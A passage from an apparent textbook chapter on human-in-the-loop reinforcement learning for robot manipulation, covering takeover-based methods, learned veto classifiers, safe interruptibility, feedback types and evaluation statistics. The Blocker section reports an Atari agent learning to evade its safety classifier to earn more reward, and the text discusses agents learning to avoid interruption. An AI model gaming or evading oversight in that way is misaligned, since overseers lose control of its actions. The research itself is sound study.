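| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. HIL-SERL's policies assembled the whole shelf in all ten attempts, while imitation did so in one of ten. A perfect score in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

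People took over often at first and gradually less as training went on. The share of steps under human control fell to 0% on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it, and the takeovers became shorter. Under HG-DAgger, the operators had to keep taking over, and their total time at the controls didn't reliably fall.

Further tests on three of the tasks measured the effect of takeovers. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card, 0% with the dashboard and 100% with the pan. The robot therefore needed takeovers to succeed reliably where it had to react to contact, as it does with a plug, but it could learn to flip an object without them.

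Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the critic then overestimates future reward and training can become unstable.

Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested it on five tasks and got an average success rate of 58%, with 73% for insertion and 10% for assembly. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, got 98% for pressing a bell, 36% for pushing a ball and 16% for moving a sandbag. Both groups were promoting a method of their own, and neither repeated the original tasks. Still, their results suggest that a new user shouldn't expect 100%. Luo and colleagues note that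 they did not vary conditions extensively or test in unstructured surroundings.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A technician can often see that the arm is doing badly even if she can't free the plug well herself. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) learns from her decision to step in. The program gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. In the example, the third push, at step 92, gets −1. The program also stores her seven steps, but their reward of 0 doesn't mark them as good.

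If the arm has another move at step 92 that avoids a takeover, the best value in that state is still 0, so the push at step 91 gets no penalty. If every move it tries there makes her take over, the penalty spreads to step 91, and from there to earlier moves. The arm can therefore learn to avoid the rim altogether instead of freeing itself each time.

No one has to define success, but the technician has to step in for every kind of bad behaviour. An arm that hovers beside the socket indefinitely gets the highest possible score, 0, unless she takes over when it stalls.

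The method assumes that she is more likely to take over after a bad action than after a good one. Her own steering can be poor. Luo and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, H) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here H is the shortfall of the technician's own handling, and J is the shortfall of the policy she has in mind when she judges the arm. δ is the loss in value she tolerates before stepping in, and ε measures how often the learned policy differs from those two. The corresponding limit for DAgger has H in place of min(J, H), so a teacher who judges well but handles the arm poorly limits DAgger but not RLIF. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 100 times δε, so a tolerant technician can still end up with an arm that performs poorly.

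The simulated experiments used programs as teachers and scored policies on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. On a two-legged walking task, RLIF scored 103 with a teacher that scored only about 20. HG-DAgger scored 12 with an equally poor teacher. When the poor teacher stepped in at random moments, RLIF scored only 19. With a strong teacher, random timing hardly mattered, and RLIF scored 107.

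These poor teachers decided when to step in by consulting a separate estimate of each action's value, which could be much better than their own skill. RLIF did worse when the researchers made that estimate less accurate. A human novice may be both unskilled and a poor judge of when to step in. But RLIF has worked with a human operator, who trained a robot arm to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm reached a 100% success rate after six rounds, or 20 minutes, and also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

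### Treating the takeover as a preference

At step 93 the arm's policy chose a push, but the technician overrode it and backed the arm away. OHP-RL (online human preference as guidance in reinforcement learning) stores both actions and treats hers as the preferred one. It assumes only that her action was better than the policy's, not that it was the best possible.

OHP-RL trains the actor and critic on reward much as HIL-SERL does, and adds a second loss for the actor:

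loss = β(s) (distance from her action − distance from the rejected action)

Suppose she moved the arm back 1 mm when it had proposed moving forward 1 mm. If the policy now proposes 0.5 mm forward, it is 1.5 mm from her action and 0.5 mm from the rejected one, so the difference is +1. If it proposes 0.5 mm back, the difference is −1, and at her exact action it is −2. Moving back 3 mm also gives −2, so exaggerating her correction doesn't reduce this loss any further.

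The factor β(s) is a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network learns for each state. Where the technician stepped in, the program trains it towards

σ(Q(s, her action) − Q(s, the policy's current action))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the critic values her action at 0.8 and the arm's current choice at 0.2, the target is 0.65. Once the arm's choice is worth 0.8 and hers only 0.5, the target drops to 0.43. In the arm's ordinary practice, the program trains the gate towards zero, so that her preference doesn't spread to states where she never expressed one.

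Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a real robot arm with the bell, ball and sandbag tasks, but they don't say how many trials they ran. The SiLRI method partly imitates the person's actions.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL's clear lead over SiLRI is on the ball task. To test their claim about imperfect teachers, Mo and colleagues repeated the sandbag task with takeovers that only moved the robot out of danger, without bringing it closer to success. SiLRI fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL, which makes a weaker assumption about the takeovers, fell from 68% to 52%.

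The preferences were also much less effective without the task reward, with success at pressing the bell falling from 100% to 34%. The exact formula for the gate seems less important. A version that trained the gate towards 0.5 wherever the person stepped in also succeeded every time, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4.

### Vetoes and a classifier that learns them

In all these methods, the technician can step in after trouble has started. But if one bad push can break the socket, she has to stop it before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent could learn a task without causing any catastrophe. They defined a catastrophic action as one the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training.

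For the first few hours, a person watches every step. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, a safe action replaces it, and the agent gets a penalty. The program records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it, and trains a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker then takes over from the person and checks every action from then on. This extends the bans that Abel, Salvatier and colleagues tested with hand-written rules, because the person no longer has to state the rule.

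Two of the researchers oversaw agents in three Atari games, which were slowed down so that a person could keep up. The Blocker then supervised each agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes, and the agent mastered the game |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes, and good play |
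| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

Saunders and colleagues chose dangers that the player could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Vetoes work well against such dangers. A technician can block a hard push just before it happens, but a veto can't undo a bad grip that the arm took on the plug ten seconds earlier.

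They also tried giving agents the penalty without blocking the action. Those agents caused fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*. As the network kept learning about the rest of the game, its estimate of the danger faded, and it had to repeat the mistake to relearn the danger. The Pong Blocker did not have this problem, even when the researchers used it on an agent previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

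Road Runner was the hardest case because the agent gained from getting past the Blocker. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, though, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. The Blocker probably missed the danger because that position looked different from its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

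The Blocker is trained to imitate a person's decisions, so, like a cloned policy, it is less reliable in states that differ from those it was trained on. The learning agent adds to this problem because it keeps searching for states in which the Blocker fails, as long as those failures earn it more reward.

The human labour needed for a Blocker depends on how rare the danger is:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time a person needs to check one action, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of actions checked for each catastrophic one. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Similarly, if the arm threatened the socket once in 10,000 steps, a technician would have to watch 1.2 million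 steps to see 120 examples, which would take more than 33 hours at full speed.

### What the agent learns when someone overrides it

When the technician replaces the arm's push with a move back, the result no longer comes from the action the arm chose. The learning algorithm has to assign the result to either the push or the move back.

Suppose that backing off leads to a state worth 0.8. If the program records the action the motors carried out, the Q of backing off moves towards 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.79, which is correct. If it records the action the arm chose, the Q of pushing moves towards 0.79 instead. The arm will then keep pushing, and it will break the socket the first time the technician is away. Saunders and colleagues' scheme includes a penalty partly for this reason. Their agent attaches the result to its own choice, but a penalty of −1 lowers the target for pushing to −0.21.

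Even when the right action is recorded, overrides can change the value of earlier moves. Suppose a short route to the socket is worth 0.9 and a long one 0.7, and the technician stops the arm on half its trips along the short route, which ends the attempt with no reward. SARSA learns from what actually happens next, so the value of entering the short route falls to about 0.45 and the arm learns to take the long one. Q-learning uses only the value of the best next action, so it still values the short route at about 0.9 and the arm keeps choosing it.

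Orseau and Armstrong made this distinction in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They showed that interruptions don't teach a Q-learning agent to avoid being interrupted, and that SARSA needs a small change for the same to be true. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to all cases where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. They found that some common algorithms ignore such changes completely, while others learn to avoid the ones that reduce reward.

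Either behaviour can be a fault. If the technician stops the arm because she needs to reach across the bench, the arm shouldn't learn anything about the route. If she stops it because the route scrapes a cable, a plain Q-learning agent won't learn that the route is bad unless the stop also carries a penalty, as it does in RLIF.

HIL-SERL records the executed action and estimates the value of the next state from what the arm's own policy would do there, but it can still overvalue the arm's actions. In the example, the technician's rescue makes the state at step 93 look valuable, and the critic passes most of that value back to the three pushes that caused the jam. With γ at 0.99, the first push gets a value of about 0.86. That would be accurate if the arm could already free itself, because the jam would then only delay it slightly. Early in training it can't, so the estimate is too high and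 makes the arm more likely to push.

Liu and colleagues try to remove this undeserved credit. Their program, PACT, first learns from demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. It then looks for a stretch before each takeover where the estimate falls, such as the three pushes. At the moment of the takeover, it checks whether the critic wrongly values the arm's action above the person's. If the critic gives 0.7 to pushing and 0.5 to backing off, PACT subtracts up to 0.2 from the targets for the steps in that stretch, subtracting most from the latest ones. It also trains the actor directly towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

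On the five tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL. A person controlled the robot for 32% of steps rather than 47%, and average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. Success rose most in assembly, from 10% to 62.5%, although a person still controlled the robot for almost half the steps in training.

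## Which feedback to ask for and how far to trust it

A technician with two free hours could steer a robot arm through insertions, rate recordings of its attempts, or stand by to take over. Most experiments that compare these options use programs instead of human teachers, so they can't establish which is best for her. An engineer has to start by considering what this teacher can do and the consequences of her mistakes.

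### Five questions before choosing

1. Can the teacher do the task through the agent's controls? Ten tries with the joystick will answer this better than her job title. If she fails most of them, her demonstrations and takeovers will contain a lot of fumbling.
2. Can she recognise a good attempt? The engineer can show her recordings whose outcome the sensors have already settled and count how many she gets right.
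3. How fast does the agent act? If it is too fast for live advice, she can steer it, judge recordings afterwards, or give advice in a slowed-down simulator.
4. What does one signal cost? Warnell and colleagues' bowling trainers gave about one score a second, while Schiavi and colleagues took nearly five seconds for each directional cue. A demonstration costs the whole attempt plus the reset.
5. What does an error cost? On the bench, a bad takeover can bend a pin. In learning, a wrong ban does more lasting harm than a wrong suggestion.

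Here are illustrative answers for two people who might teach the robot arm.

| Question | Expert operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Plugs seated in ten tries at the controls | 9 | 2 |
| Recordings judged correctly, out of 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Able to keep up with the arm | Yes, by steering | No |
| Time for 30 successful demonstrations, at 40 seconds a try | 22 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Typical mistake | A second of hesitation | A bent pin, or a clumsy recovery that the arm copies |

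The expert should record the 30 demonstrations and then take over when the arm gets stuck. The algorithm should learn from the reward for seating the plug as well as from her demonstrations and takeovers. Once the arm seats plugs reliably, she can compare recordings to teach it how gently to seat them.

The novice is nearly as good a judge as the expert, so it makes sense to use her judgement. She could rate about 500 simulator recordings, at 12 seconds each, in the 100 minutes that 30 demonstrations would take her. Her ratings help because almost every early attempt earns a reward of zero, even though some come much closer than others. On the bench she should have a stop button, and the program should treat a stop as a sign that the arm did something wrong, but it shouldn't copy whatever she does next. These recommendations would change if she practised and started seating eight plugs out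 of ten.

### Why a few demonstrations can beat a few comparisons

Theory gives some support for starting with demonstrations and moving to comparisons later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that the full set of possible comparisons narrows down a person's reward function more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

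They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time and force. Each signal then says that one trajectory is at least as good as another, which rules out every set of weights w that disagrees:

w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(other)) ≥ 0

Here Φ is the discounted total of each feature over a trajectory. The fewer weights remain possible, the more the feedback has revealed.

Suppose only time and force matter to the technician, and she dislikes one newton of force as much as k seconds of waiting. The penalty for an insertion is then its time plus k times its force. Her k is 3.2, but she has never thought about it in numbers, so the program has to infer it from her feedback on these insertions.

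| Insertion | Time (s) | Force (N) | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 17.6 |
| B | 10 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 18.8 |
| D | 12 | 5 | 28.0 |
| E | 9 | 6 | 28.2 |
| F | 14 | 5 | 30.0 |
| G | 10.5 | 6 | 29.7 |

If she demonstrates A, the program treats A as at least as good as everything else on the list. A is at least as good as B only if k is at most 4, and at least as good as C only if k is at least 2. One demonstration therefore puts k between 2 and 4, while a single comparison can give only one of those limits.

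But she would demonstrate A every time from this starting position, so more demonstrations wouldn't narrow the range. Asking her to compare pairs of other insertions would narrow it. If she prefers D to E, k must be at least 3, and if she prefers G to F, it can be at most 3.5. All four are poor insertions that she would never demonstrate, but her preferences between them show how she weighs time against force.

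The proof likewise treats feedback as comparisons between trajectories. A demonstration compares the best trajectory with others that have the same start, a correction compares trajectories that have the same start, and a stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself. Comparison feedback can cover all of these pairs and many more.

An engineer who can collect only a few signals can't choose which kind to ask for from a result that assumes every possible comparison. The arm's last six moves alone allow nearly three million sequences, and so about 4.5 trillion pairs to compare. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five signals of each kind on a small grid, the ranking of the kinds changed. Demonstrations left the fewest rewards still possible, and stops left the most.

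Both results also assume a teacher who never makes a mistake. If the novice means to demonstrate A but is slow at the controls and produces B, the program will infer that k is at least 4 and rule out the true value.

The choice of which trajectories to compare also matters. In a grid with lava, stops were more informative than comparisons when the program selected signals at random. The stops came just before the agent entered the lava, and entering lava affected the reward most, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

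Even unlimited feedback can leave gaps if it all comes from one setting. If the cable always hangs clear of the robot arm in the simulator, no comparison can show whether the technician minds the arm scraping it. Larian and colleagues wrote a program that chooses the layouts and feedback signals that rule out the most possible reward functions. On ten grids not used for teaching, the resulting policies did as well as the best possible ones, while feedback spread at random over the training grids gave worse results. The program needs to know the true reward in advance, so a technician could not simply run it, but the engineer can still vary the cable and socket before collecting the technician's answers.

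### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers ten simulated environments: six locomotion tasks (running, walking, hopping or swimming), one robot arm task and three driving tasks. Programs with access to the true reward generated all the feedback.

| Kind | How the program generated it |
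|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted clips into ten equal bands by return and scored them from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with the higher return, and skipped pairs that were nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Had trained agents perform the task, and preferred the result to random behaviour |
| Correction | Restarted a trained agent from the beginning of a clip, and kept the result if it beat the original |
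| Description | Grouped similar states and actions, and gave the average reward of each group |
| Descriptive preference | Said which of two such groups had the higher average reward |

For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or on 10,000 groups for the descriptive kinds. A new agent then learned from that reward model alone. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

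When the feedback contained no errors, some kinds produced agents as good as the trained experts in three environments. In other environments, such as the swimming task and a four-legged walking task called Ant, the agents did much worse than those that learned from the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked better for swimming. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, which researchers often treat as the default.

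The descriptions had an unusual advantage because they supplied the true reward, averaged over similar moments, at 10,000 points. A technician who knows that high force without movement means a jam still couldn't tell you that such moments are worth −0.37. Exact numbers can't fully explain why descriptions did well, since descriptive preferences also did well and give only an order. Both kinds of feedback refer to individual moments, so the reward model doesn't have to work out which part of a 50-step clip mattered. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

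Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the rewards behind the feedback, so a comparison was most likely to flip when two clips had nearly equal rewards. The reward models trained on descriptions stayed the most accurate, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors made the model rely on clear differences instead of tiny ones.

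These tests cover random slips only, not mistaken beliefs or rising standards.

All of this feedback was simulated, and few people could have given so much. Just watching 10,000 clips of 50 steps at the arm's speed would take 14 hours. The results are best read as a ranking of how much each kind of feedback could convey if it were plentiful and came from someone who knew the exact reward.

### An accurate reward model can still train a bad agent

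Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward matched the true one on clips held out from training. This match was a poor guide to the agent's performance. In Ant, the rewards matched closely, but the agents did badly. For a simulated humanoid, the match was weaker, yet some agents came close to expert performance, particularly with demonstrations.

The small constant bonus makes the arm hover, even though adding the same amount to every step leaves the correlation with the true reward at 1. Potential-based shaping can do the opposite, lowering the correlation without changing the best policy. A model can also be accurate on the recorded clips but wrong about the new states that the agent reaches by pursuing the reward it predicts.

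*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) used a measure of reward error that ignores constant shifts and potential-based shaping, and still found a mismatch between reward accuracy and policy performance. On one grid, a learned reward with an error of 0.380 produced a policy that scored 82, while one with an error of 0.383 produced a policy that scored 100, on a scale where 100 is about the best possible. An engineer should therefore judge feedback by how many plugs the resulting policy seats, and use the reward model's accuracy only to look for faults.

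### Mixing kinds of feedback

An engineer might ask for several kinds of feedback if each reveals something different. The simplest way to combine them is to train a reward model on each kind and average the outputs. When Metz and colleagues did this with all six kinds, the averaged reward matched the best single kind in one running task but was average or worse in a walking task.

Baur and colleagues instead trained one reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, with a separate probability formula to interpret each kind. This did much better than averaging, and using all four kinds gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of six environments. Part of the gain could have come from having more feedback, so they repeated the test with the total number of signals fixed. Mixtures still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, such as balancing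 a pole, but on the small grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

They also tested what happens when one kind of feedback is less reliable than the program assumes. On two grids, the mixture kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty signals were comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they were demonstrations. This is probably because the program treats every step of a demonstration as showing the best action in that state, so one clumsy run gives it many wrong examples. The grids also used only one demonstration, so no better one could offset it. Programs again generated all the feedback, but the result is a good reason to leave out a novice's demonstrations, even if there are plenty of ratings to balance them.

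### When people advise and when they grade

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of feedback. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning taught an agent to drive a car out of a valley in the Mountain Car task. Ten graded the agent's last action as right or wrong, and ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next. All the students first heard an explanation of how to solve the task. The agent waited half a second at each step for a key press, and each student continued until the agent seemed to have learned or the student wanted to stop.

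The students who gave advice were about twice as accurate as those who graded, and their accuracy varied less. They also gave feedback on more than twice as many steps. As a share of the steps available, they responded almost twice as often, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 11% of the time if the two groups were alike. Bignold and colleagues called it significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of the weakest result they counted as significant, instead of the usual 0.05. The difference in accuracy is easily large enough to be significant at the usual threshold.

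They suspect that delay explains much of it. If the arm picks at random between two moves and every signal arrives one step late, a thumbs-up gets applied to the next move and is correct only half the time. A late "tilt left" is still correct unless the best move has changed, so if it changes once in 20 steps, the advice is wrong only 5% of the time. The students' errors fit this account. Most of the wrong advice came in the middle of the valley, where the best direction switches, while wrong grades occurred everywhere.

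Mountain Car favours advice because the students had only two actions to recommend and had just heard the rule for choosing between them. The arm has twelve moves, and a novice who doesn't know which one will free the plug may still be able to tell whether the last one helped. The experiment supports asking for advice when the teacher knows the right action. It also shows that even teachers who know the right action can give very inaccurate live grades.

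### How human errors show, and how to check for them

An engineer can test for the common errors with a few planted items, before or during the real teaching.

| Error | How it shows | Check | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Scores fit an earlier move better than the latest one | Make the arm drop the plug at random moments and time her response | Shift scores by the measured delay, or slow the simulator |
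| Fatigue | Fewer and less careful answers late in a session | Repeat early clips at the end, and again after a break | Shorten the sessions |
| Inconsistency | Different answers to the same clip | Repeat clips without warning | Give each answer less weight, or collect several |
| Praise that fades | Lower scores for the same behaviour as the arm improves | Slip first-week clips into later sessions | Ask for new ratings, or use comparisons |
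| Interface distortion | Answers depend on the display or the buttons | Show the same clips from another camera, or swap left and right | Redesign the screen or controls |
| Mistaken belief | The same wrong answer every time | Include clips whose outcome the sensors have settled | Explain the task again |

Repeated comparisons also give a number that the learning program can use. If the technician picks the better of two clips with probability p, and her errors are independent, she will give the same answer twice with probability

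p² + (1 − p)²

If a teacher agrees with herself 82% of the time, p is about 0.9. In the reward-rational model, that corresponds to a β of about 2.2 for clips whose rewards differ by one point. The estimate needs a fair number of repeats, since with 50 pairs an observed 82% is compatible with a p from about 0.82 to 0.96. She may also recognise a clip and remember her answer, which would make her look more consistent than she is.

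Agreement with herself doesn't show that she is right, which is why the engineer also needs clips with known outcomes.

Fatigue and rising standards can look alike because both lead to fewer thumbs-up. A break should restore a tired teacher, but a teacher whose standards have risen will still score an old clip lower than before. Comparisons should suffer less from rising standards because the teacher judges both clips at the same moment, but they can still be tedious. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a learner asked so many questions that some people reported they had begun to "turn their brain off".

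When most of a teacher's feedback is positive, the teacher may be biased, or the agent may be choosing well most of the time. In the Mountain Car experiment, 66% of the grades were positive, which Bignold and colleagues take as a bias because it is above 50%. But an unbiased teacher would also give about 66% positive grades to an agent that chose well two-thirds of the time. To measure a bias, the engineer needs a set of clips in which exactly half the moves are good.

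The interface may limit what a teacher can express. The students who gave advice had keys for left and right but none for coasting, the car's third action. This did no harm because the solution never requires coasting. But if the arm's control panel had a button for every move and none for "wait", the program couldn't tell whether the technician wanted the arm to hold still or had stopped paying attention. Displays can also omit information the teacher needs. A video of an insertion doesn't show the force at the wrist, so the technician may rate a harsh insertion and a gentle one the same. If her ratings change when the engineer adds a force reading to the screen, her earlier ratings didn't account for something she cares about.

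Her own impression of how much she helped can't reliably replace these checks. Most students in both groups in Bignold and colleagues' study were content with how much they had contributed, although one group had given feedback on less than half as many steps as the other. A direct test is to train the arm with and without her feedback, from the same starting policy and for the same amount of practice, and count the plugs each version seats. In a simulator, this takes mostly computing time.

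### Simulated teachers and real ones

Simulated teachers are popular because they are cheap, fast and repeatable, but their errors are usually simpler than human ones. To allow for human mistakes, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had their simulated teacher give the wrong answer 10% of the time. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) measured a much larger gap between a simulated teacher and real ones, in a task where an agent had to learn several behaviours.

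In their method, the teacher either assigns a short piece of behaviour to a category or marks it as irrelevant. In the human test, the agent moved around a flat circular room with four target areas. The researchers gave 400 labels themselves, in 12 sessions totalling about 20 minutes, or roughly three seconds a label. They disagreed with the simulated teacher on 30% of the labels.

Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this partly to randomness in both sets of labels, but more to the simulated teacher's rule, which judged a path strictly by whether the agent was inside the target area. People could reasonably accept a path that ended just outside it. The same problem could arise with the plug if a simulated teacher failed every insertion that stopped half a millimetre short, while the technician accepted those that made good electrical contact.

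Despite the disagreement, the agent learned similar behaviours from both sets of labels. This is encouraging, but it comes from one easy task in which a still picture of the path showed everything the teachers needed to judge, and the teachers were the method's designers. A 30% disagreement about borderline cases is also less harmful than a 30% error rate on clear ones.

Kharyal and colleagues tested their rating method, R4, with eight participants. Each rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated tasks, a jointed arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. Participants were free to choose the number of rating classes and used from 4 to 12. Some classes contained only one clip, whereas the simulated ratings for the same kind of test had been spread evenly across classes.

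The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have noticed something that the task's reward leaves out, such as jerky movement. Showing them the same clip more than once would help to distinguish these explanations. Agents trained on the human ratings scored only slightly lower on the task's own reward than agents trained on simulated ratings. This is better evidence than a test on the researchers themselves, but only seven people rated one task and six the other.

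The participants also found the work easy. They averaged 2.05 on a standard workload questionnaire with answers from 1 (low) to 7 (high). They were less sure that they had done it well, and scored their own success at 4.86. The participants only gave ratings, so these scores can't show that ratings are easier than comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues base that claim on White and colleagues, who found that people reported less mental effort and more success with ratings.

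Tests like this are less common than they should be. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review by two of their co-authors, Muslimani and Taylor, of work on learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. So for most of these methods, an engineer has no published evidence of how well they work with feedback from an ordinary technician, and it makes sense to try a small batch of the technician's feedback before asking for thousands of answers.

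## Poor performance as a sign that help is needed

Retzlaff and colleagues call poor performance the first indicator that a person should intervene. If the robot arm seats 12 out of 20 plugs in Monday's test, whether that score is poor depends on what the owners need, what a simpler machine could do and how the arm did last week. Luck also affects the score, because an arm with a true success rate of 60% will seat 15 or more plugs out of 20 in about one test in eight.

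### What to measure, and against what

The return is always available because training requires it, but it combines success and speed in one number. With γ at 0.99, an average return of 0.41 could come from an arm that seats half its plugs in 20 steps each, or from one that seats every plug in 89 steps. The engineer should therefore record the success rate, the time to finish and any damage separately.

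Two methods can have similar success rates but take different amounts of time. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares its SiLRI method with HG-DAgger on a robot closing a trash bin. SiLRI succeeded in all 15 tests and HG-DAgger in 14, but HG-DAgger needed about 25 more steps per attempt.

Each result also needs something to compare it with:

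- **A target** shows whether the arm is ready for work. The owners might require 95% success and no bent pins.
- **A simple baseline** shows whether learning is worth the trouble. If a fixed program that pushes the plug in a small spiral seats 70%, the arm's 60% is poor.
- **The arm's own earlier results** show whether it is still improving. An arm at 60% that gains five points a day mostly needs more practice, while one that has stayed at 90% for two weeks probably needs something else to reach 95%.

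### How many trials it takes

If the arm seats a share p of n plugs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for Monday's test is about 21 percentage points, so the true success rate could be from 39% to 81%. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tests, gives a margin of about 30 points for 10 trials and 10 points for 100 when the success rate is near 50%.

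Comparing two policies takes more trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 seconds per trial, that is about two hours for each policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of trials as well as the percentage, and gives the example of two policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), an 18-point difference after 20 trials each still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score is better.

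The margin formula fails when the arm makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. A direct calculation works better. If the arm fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the engineer finds the p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 trials without a failure, the arm's failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or about an hour and 40 minutes. If the engineer plans to allow one failure, it takes 473 trials.

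These calculations assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies, meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every trial. If the engineer runs all 299 trials on one socket, even 299 successes are little evidence that the plug will go into other sockets.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the arm's true success rate stays at 80%, and the engineer calls the technician whenever the arm seats 13 or fewer plugs in a daily test of 20. The chance of a false alarm is about 9% on any one day but 60% over ten days. The rule also has a one-in-four chance of missing a real drop to 60% on a given day. A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks at the results and lets the engineer stop as soon as they are clear enough. *Physical AI* describes one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond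 Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded results, which for the arm could include how far the plug went in.

### Telling a plateau from noise

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Changing it changes the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries and the order in which it replays old steps, so two training runs with the same settings can end very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote.

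Suppose the engineer trains the arm in the simulator with five seeds, and its success rate changes by +6, −3, +9, −1 and +4 percentage points between the first and second million steps. The average change is +3. Its standard error is

s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the changes (4.95) and n is the number of runs, so it comes to 2.2 points. For five runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, from −3 to +9 points. The engineer can't call this a plateau yet, because a gain of nine points would be worth waiting for. With 20 runs and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about 2.3 points.

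Researchers disagree about how many seeds are enough. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, relate the number to the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because outliers affect it less and its uncertainty is small even with a handful of runs. It also recommends bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the runs. But *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that bootstrap intervals were unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

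That standard is for researchers who compare algorithms across a set of problems. An engineer deciding only whether to call the technician can accept a rougher answer, since an afternoon of unnecessary demonstrations may take fewer resources than 100 training runs. The engineer should also look at the outliers, which the interquartile mean gives little weight to. If one run out of five gets stuck while the others keep improving, continuing with one of the four is probably less work than teaching the stuck one.

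### When a low score is a false alarm

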